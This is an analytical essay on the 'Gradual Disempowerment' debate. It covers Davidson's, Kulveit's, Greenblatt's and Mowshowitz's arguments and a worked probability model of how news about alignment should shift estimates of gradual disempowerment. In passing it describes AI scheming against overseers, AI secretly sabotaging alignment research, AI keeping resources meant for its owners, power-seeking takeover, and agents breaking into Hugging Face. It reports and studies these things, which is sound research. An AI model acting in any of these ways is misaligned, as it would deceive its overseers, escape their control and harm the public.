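One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* worried about gradual disempowerment in addition to AI takeover. They put the chance of something like gradual disempowerment, or extreme power concentration and loss of democracy, at about 40%, and the chance of scheming, in which an AI secretly works against the people overseeing it, at about 20%. They thought safety measures could bring the risk of a direct takeover through scheming down to about 10%.

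These figures came up in an argument with someone who expected AI to concentrate power in a few human hands but doubted that humans as a whole would lose it. The sceptic mainly argued that shareholders, politicians and consumers would still notice bad results and could change course. The commenter replied that noticing is often not enough. AI companies keep building systems they consider dangerous because they expect competitors to do so anyway, and governments have done too little about climate change despite clear scientific warnings. People may also enjoy using AI so much that they don't mind what they give up. The sceptic wondered why the world was so prosperous if people were that bad at cooperating.

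The 40% covers both gradual disempowerment and futures in which a small group of people rules. Someone could find those futures likely while agreeing with the sceptic that AI will never rule humanity. The figure also comes without an earlier estimate, so we can't tell from it whether this person once feared scheming more. But someone who gives scheming a one-in-five chance has not dismissed it, and would have little reason to use the gradual risk as cover for abandoning the older one.

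## Tom Davidson's objection that gradual disempowerment still depends on misalignment

Claim 4 is that the gradual argument is unaffected by the evidence that weakened the takeover argument. Proponents reply that the two risks are independent. Tom Davidson doubts this. In rough notes from 2025, written after he spent a couple of days on the paper on gradual disempowerment, he argues that the convincing versions of the risk either require misaligned AI or leave a few humans in control. If he is right, friendly language models should have made people less worried about both risks.

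### What Davidson thinks remains without misalignment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions will stop serving people once they no longer need human work and thought. Davidson accepts that people would lose their wages, but he argues that humans would by default still own the capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital. Even if AI systems did earn wages, building more computers would lead to more copies, and competition could push their wages down to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. States could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

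He makes a similar argument about culture. AI systems may produce most of what people read and watch, but humans with money would still choose what to consume. He agrees that ordinary citizens could lose their influence over the state when governments stop needing their work, but he doesn't see how the same process would disempower presidents and the heads of AI companies. There are perhaps a few dozen of these leaders, and they will hear about the danger in time to make a deal if their AI systems are truthful.

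Davidson accepts much of the paper's mechanism but expects it to end in power concentration, with a few humans holding nearly all the control. He thinks the paper describes a new route to that outcome, because markets and culture could disempower everyone else without the elite trying to seize power. He thinks all humans could lose power even if alignment is solved, but guesses, without giving a calculation, that this is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

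One version of gradual disempowerment does seem distinct to Davidson. In it, AI systems don't seek power but don't fully serve people either. This resembles Christiano's 2019 account of slow failure, but with somewhat better alignment. In the best case Davidson could make for it, people who want to compete have to use AI systems that do a little for them and spend more than 99% of the resources on things no human values. People adopt ideologies that excuse this, and they prefer AI systems that play down what humanity is losing. Nobody dies, so even selfish people have little reason to stop it. Davidson found this story more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely.

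Davidson mainly doubts that AI could stay partly aligned for so long. During that time, people could set millions of AIs to work on alignment research, each thinking more than a hundred times faster than a human. If these AIs were aligned well enough to make progress, they would make their successors better aligned, and those successors would do the same for the next generation. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be the familiar one of power-seeking AI.

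This reply is less convincing if the problem is that customers don't want truthful AI, rather than that companies don't know how to build it. Companies might learn how and still sell flattering AI because customers prefer it. Davidson considers this possibility, but he thinks AI will have to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that this truthfulness may well carry over to questions they can't check.

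### Asking AI for advice

A commenter on the 2025 paper, apparently the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, had raised a related objection. Suppose engineers solve "single-single alignment", so that an AI system faithfully does what one person or operator wants, with almost no loss in performance. People would then ask their AI systems where a proposed way of running a company or government would lead, and would choose something else if the answer was that humans would lose all power. Carl Shulman had used a similar argument against Critch's production web, but this commenter added that people wouldn't need to cooperate. Shareholders, board members and politicians all want to keep their own power, so their selfishness might be enough to prevent that outcome.

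The commenter also relied on the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that an AI can do for its owner whatever an equally capable, power-hungry AI could do to gain influence. If everyone has such an AI, and humans save as much as their competitors do, humans should keep roughly the share of resources they started with.

Another participant answered with a simple model in which two teams of humans and AI systems compete, and whichever has more power at the end of the week survives. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B does the same but insists that its humans stay in charge. The participant predicted that team A would win and that its humans would no longer be in control.

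The commenter replied that an aligned AI could pursue power for team B just as ruthlessly. It would only need to keep the humans alive until then and obey them about how the resources are eventually used. The commenter estimated that feeding everyone on Earth takes only about 1% of today's economic output.

Misalignment lowers team B's chance of winning. Suppose B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind team A to three months ahead, and whoever is ahead wins. Without a delay, B wins half the time. If it spends a month on safety, it wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time. If the safety work succeeds half the time, B has a 1/6 chance of winning with an AI it can trust. The commenter's numbers were only illustrative, but in this model B's handicap comes from the difficulty of aligning AI, as Davidson would expect, and would nearly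 disappear if alignment took no extra work.

Steven Byrnes was torn about the advice objection. He thought it had some force because people don't want to end up miserable or dead, but he also suspected that there is a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", by which an AI that satisfies foolish people's preferences won't make them wise. Hugo Chávez could have asked the world's best economists whether price controls would harm Venezuela, and they would have said yes, but he imposed them anyway. Early in the pandemic, American officials made it illegal to test people for COVID, though the problem with this was clear without a superintelligence's advice. They were probably asking what the standard procedure was, or how to avoid blame.

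These examples show that people ignore good advice when something else matters more to them, but they are weaker evidence that a ruler would ignore a warning that he is about to lose everything. One participant in the discussion of Davidson's notes suggested that AI advisers might give enough warning of mass death but not of a future that is merely much worse than it could have been. If so, the advice objection is strong against predictions of extinction but weaker against predictions that people will slowly lose influence while living comfortably.

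One of the paper's authors conceded that the objection was a good one. The author claimed that even perfectly faithful AI representatives might fail to solve collective problems in people's favour, but wasn't certain of this. The author thought it depended on whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together. Local governments in an arms race might use brilliant AI diplomats to end it, or the diplomats might start racing to make threats they can't withdraw. The author compared people to monkeys who own a valuable forest beside a city and have human lawyers to represent them. The lawyers are loyal, but other people in the city get richer faster, and the monkeys eventually have to sell.

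Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, doubts that the loss of labour's value would cause huge numbers of deaths. He still wants governments to require AI developers to give outside firms deep access to their models, so that these firms can compete to align the models with different users' interests. The proposal implies that people may not get AI systems that represent them unless someone acts to ensure it.

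### Kulveit's question about whose AI it is

In his replies, Jan Kulveit mostly questions the word "we" in the claim that we will ask AI for advice. He thinks chief executives and prime ministers have much less freedom than the objection assumes. A leader gets money and status from an institution and in return helps it grow or survive, often without noticing. The most capable AI systems will probably belong to such institutions. Kulveit imagines asking one of these systems about gradual disempowerment. It politely confirms that the government needs massive reform, explains that helping to destabilise the government would be illegal, and offers mental health advice.

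In his answer to Davidson, Kulveit complained that the debate uses "alignment" for very different things. It can mean that an AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and settles conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad. Kulveit thinks gradual disempowerment can happen with AI like that, and can disempower everyone. If "aligned" instead means that AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection, he agrees that gradual disempowerment can't happen.

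Davidson said this clarified the disagreement, because he is much less worried even when AI is aligned only in Kulveit's weaker sense. He asked why government AI systems would bypass the officials in charge to serve the state, and why those officials wouldn't notice and change the systems' goals. Kulveit had posed a dilemma about whom the US government's AI systems should serve. If they serve the state in general, people may end up approving whatever the systems propose. If they serve the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist.

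Kulveit pointed to the British monarchy to show that formal power can become empty. The tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king no longer decides what to collect or how to spend it, as he could in the thirteenth century. Another participant objected that kings did not lose their power so peacefully. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, James II was deposed, and later British kings gave way partly because they knew this. That sounds more like a takeover followed by surrenders. The example shows that an office can survive without its power, but it is poor evidence that the power will be lost without anyone noticing.

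Kulveit's point about culture is harder to dismiss. He thinks culture largely creates the consumer preferences that Davidson treats as a limit on what AI systems can profitably produce. He observed that anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan influence right-wing discussion on Twitter, and even what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than they are. Davidson replied that humans would own the AI systems that produce culture, which weakens the comparison. But owners who want clicks may not care what ideas their systems spread.

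Other replies described scenarios that involve misaligned AI. A co-author said the "true objection" was that safe AI would probably perform much worse than unsafe AI, so competition would stop people from using a solution to alignment even if they had one. The co-author acknowledged that the AI in use would then be misaligned. Another author imagined a government whose factions fight over its AI system's instructions until the system mainly serves the growth of one power structure. The commenter who had raised the advice objection agreed that this could be an existential problem, because the AI's goals would be badly at odds with humanity's.

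Davidson and Kulveit disagree less than they seem to, because both accept that AI serving the wrong people or institutions could disempower everyone else. Davidson would call much of this misalignment or power concentration, while Kulveit would call it gradual disempowerment. They still disagree about whether the people at the top would lose control too.

### Shell games

Soon after the paper came out, and before Davidson wrote his notes, Kulveit described how people had reacted to the argument over the previous year and a half. He compared many of their answers to a shell game, in which a trickster moves a pea between cups so that it is never under the one you choose. When he said people would lose economic power, they replied that the state would redistribute income. When he said the state would have less reason to care about them, they appealed to democratic culture. When he said AI could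 reshape culture too, they went back to the economy or the government. Each answer was reasonable on its own, but each relied more heavily on an institution that was also coming to need people less.

For example, Davidson expects people to live on income from capital. In the later exchange over his notes, Kulveit answered that property rights are only as good as the state that enforces them, and Davidson pointed out that this is already true. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf said the difference from today is that a person who loses their savings now can still work, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. That seems right, because without wages to fall back on, people would depend on the state's protection much more than they do now, even if the law stayed the same.

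Davidson asked why, if the economy, culture and the state influence one another and all three now serve people fairly well, they wouldn't keep one another doing so. Kulveit's group replies that the same pressure acts on all three at once. The group's argument depends on how strong that pressure is compared with the efforts of voters, owners and politicians to keep control, and neither side has measured this.

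Kulveit also described a "flinch", in which intelligent people follow the argument and then turn to a more familiar risk or say that future AI will solve the problem. He suggested that they do this because careers and funding in AI safety favour other questions, though he admitted that he didn't really know the cause. One researcher partly confirmed his suspicion, saying that he had many ideas for technical alignment but none for gradual disempowerment, which tempted him to dismiss the problem. Another reader thought Kulveit was overanalysing people who had read a summary, found the scenario unlikely and moved on.

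Even if people do avoid the argument, it may still be wrong. But the essay fits poorly with the charge of retreat. Kulveit complains that when he raises the gradual risk, people who worry about takeover keep changing the subject back to takeover. Someone who wanted to retreat from failed takeover forecasts would presumably have welcomed his argument.

### Mowshowitz's two phases

Mowshowitz places gradual disempowerment after other problems. In what he calls Phase 1, people have to align AI and prevent catastrophic misuse, or they lose. If they succeed, they reach Phase 2, where AI increasingly outperforms humans at almost everything and people have to find a stable way to remain in control. On this view, facing gradual disempowerment would be the good scenario, because humanity would have survived Phase 1.

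He says the AI systems in Phase 2 need not be misaligned, misunderstand their instructions or conspire against anyone. Even if every person, company and government had a superintelligence that obeyed its user, users who kept checking their AI would lose to users who didn't, because an AI that can pursue a goal by itself is faster than one that waits for permission. Once enough users had stopped checking, humans would no longer make the important decisions. He thinks this would be harder to prevent than the development of powerful AI, since people would have to coordinate to restrain its use everywhere.

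Davidson would ask what goal the users gave their systems. A user could tell an AI to make money without supervision and hand over the proceeds, as an investor does with a fund manager. If the AI complies, the user has given up daily decisions but keeps the proceeds. To get from there to a loss of all human control, Mowshowitz has to assume that users choose goals carelessly or that AI systems keep the resources they were supposed to return. But he also expects many people to deliberately make their AI systems fully independent, in which case nobody would be entitled to the proceeds.

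Mowshowitz also considers asking an aligned superintelligence how to solve the Phase 2 problem, and says this "could work". He prefers it to asking AI to solve alignment, because in Phase 2 people would already have an AI they could trust. But he wouldn't want it to be the main plan, because people may first take irreversible steps, such as making very powerful models available to everyone. So he accepts part of the advice objection and disagrees mainly about whether the advice would come in time.

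### When good news about alignment should reduce the gradual worry

To test the claim of independence, one needs two estimates of the probability of gradual disempowerment, one for a world with misaligned AI and one for a world without it. The overall probability is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each world is:

P(gradual) = P(gradual | misaligned) × P(misaligned) + P(gradual | aligned) × P(aligned)

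The vertical bar means "if". News about alignment changes the total unless the two estimates are equal. If the news has no other effect on the gradual risk, the total changes by the gap between the two estimates multiplied by the change in the probability of misalignment. The probabilities in the next three examples are invented.

**(a) Alignment matters a little.** Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of misaligned AI. They give gradual disempowerment a 30% chance if AI is misaligned and a 20% chance if it isn't, so their overall estimate for gradual disempowerment is 15% + 10% = 25%. Language models then turn out friendlier than they expected, and they lower the chance of misalignment to 20%. Their new estimate for gradual disempowerment is 6% + 16% = 22%, a drop of only 3 percentage points, even though the chance of misalignment fell by 30.

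**(b) Alignment matters a lot.** Someone else agrees about everything except the chance of gradual disempowerment if there is no misalignment, which they put at 2%. Their total starts at 15% + 1% = 16%. After the same news, it falls to 6% + 1.6% = 7.6%, less than half the original figure.

**(c) Takeover would come first.** A third person thinks gradual disempowerment can happen only if takeover doesn't happen first, and gives it a 20% chance in that case. They start with a 40% chance of takeover, so the chance of gradual disempowerment is 60% × 20% = 12%. Good news then lowers their chance of takeover to 10%, which raises the chance of gradual disempowerment to 90% × 20% = 18%. Its share of the combined risk rises from 23% (12/52) to 64% (18/28), even though the combined risk falls from 52% to 28%.

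Davidson's view of total human disempowerment resembles (b). Anyone who holds this view and became more optimistic about alignment because of language models should also have become less worried about gradual disempowerment. If they kept their old estimate of the risk without giving a new reason, a critic could fairly say they had shielded their conclusion from the evidence.

An honest forecaster in position (c) would start talking mostly about gradual disempowerment without having retreated. They would still accept that takeover had once looked more likely, and would say so if asked. Mowshowitz's two phases follow this pattern, and Kulveit comes close to it when he says that gradual disempowerment is most relevant in worlds where a rapid loss of control doesn't happen first.

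The result in (c) depends on the 20% staying fixed, and Davidson would say it shouldn't. If good news about alignment also reduced that figure to 10%, the gradual risk would fall from the original 12% to 9%. The gradual risk would be unchanged if the figure fell to about 13%. Even at 10%, though, the gradual risk would make up 9/19, or 47%, of the combined risk, twice its original share. A forecaster could therefore reasonably spend more time on gradual disempowerment while worrying less about it. A critic needs to know the forecaster's probability estimates to tell whether they have updated honestly, since they could write more about the risk either way.

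Example (c) also rules out a takeover at the end of gradual disempowerment, which Duvenaud and one of his co-authors think is possible.

The choice between (a) and (b) depends partly on what counts as gradual disempowerment. If it includes a future in which a few hundred people control everything, Davidson thinks it could quite plausibly happen with aligned AI, and the 2% is much too low. If every human has to lose control, 2% is closer to his view. *Gradual Disempowerment* refers to humanity as a whole, but some of its most convincing arguments, such as the one about states that no longer need taxpayers, concern ordinary citizens. Proponents shouldn't rely on those arguments to defend the harder claim that everyone would lose control.

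Friendly chatbots are some evidence against AI that plots to seize power, but much weaker evidence that AI will tell a company's directors things they don't want to hear, or that an AI running a ministry will serve the public. A researcher who now thinks scheming is less likely might even think Davidson's partly aligned systems are more likely, because some of the probability taken from scheming has to go to them. Others might think that models which follow instructions so well will also give honest advice about politics, and they would have to lower their estimates of both scheming and partial alignment.

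The same reasoning applies to bad news. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, someone with the estimates in (b) should have become more worried about gradual disempowerment, because misalignment looked more likely. Someone reasoning as in (c) should have become slightly less worried about it, because a takeover looked more likely to come first.
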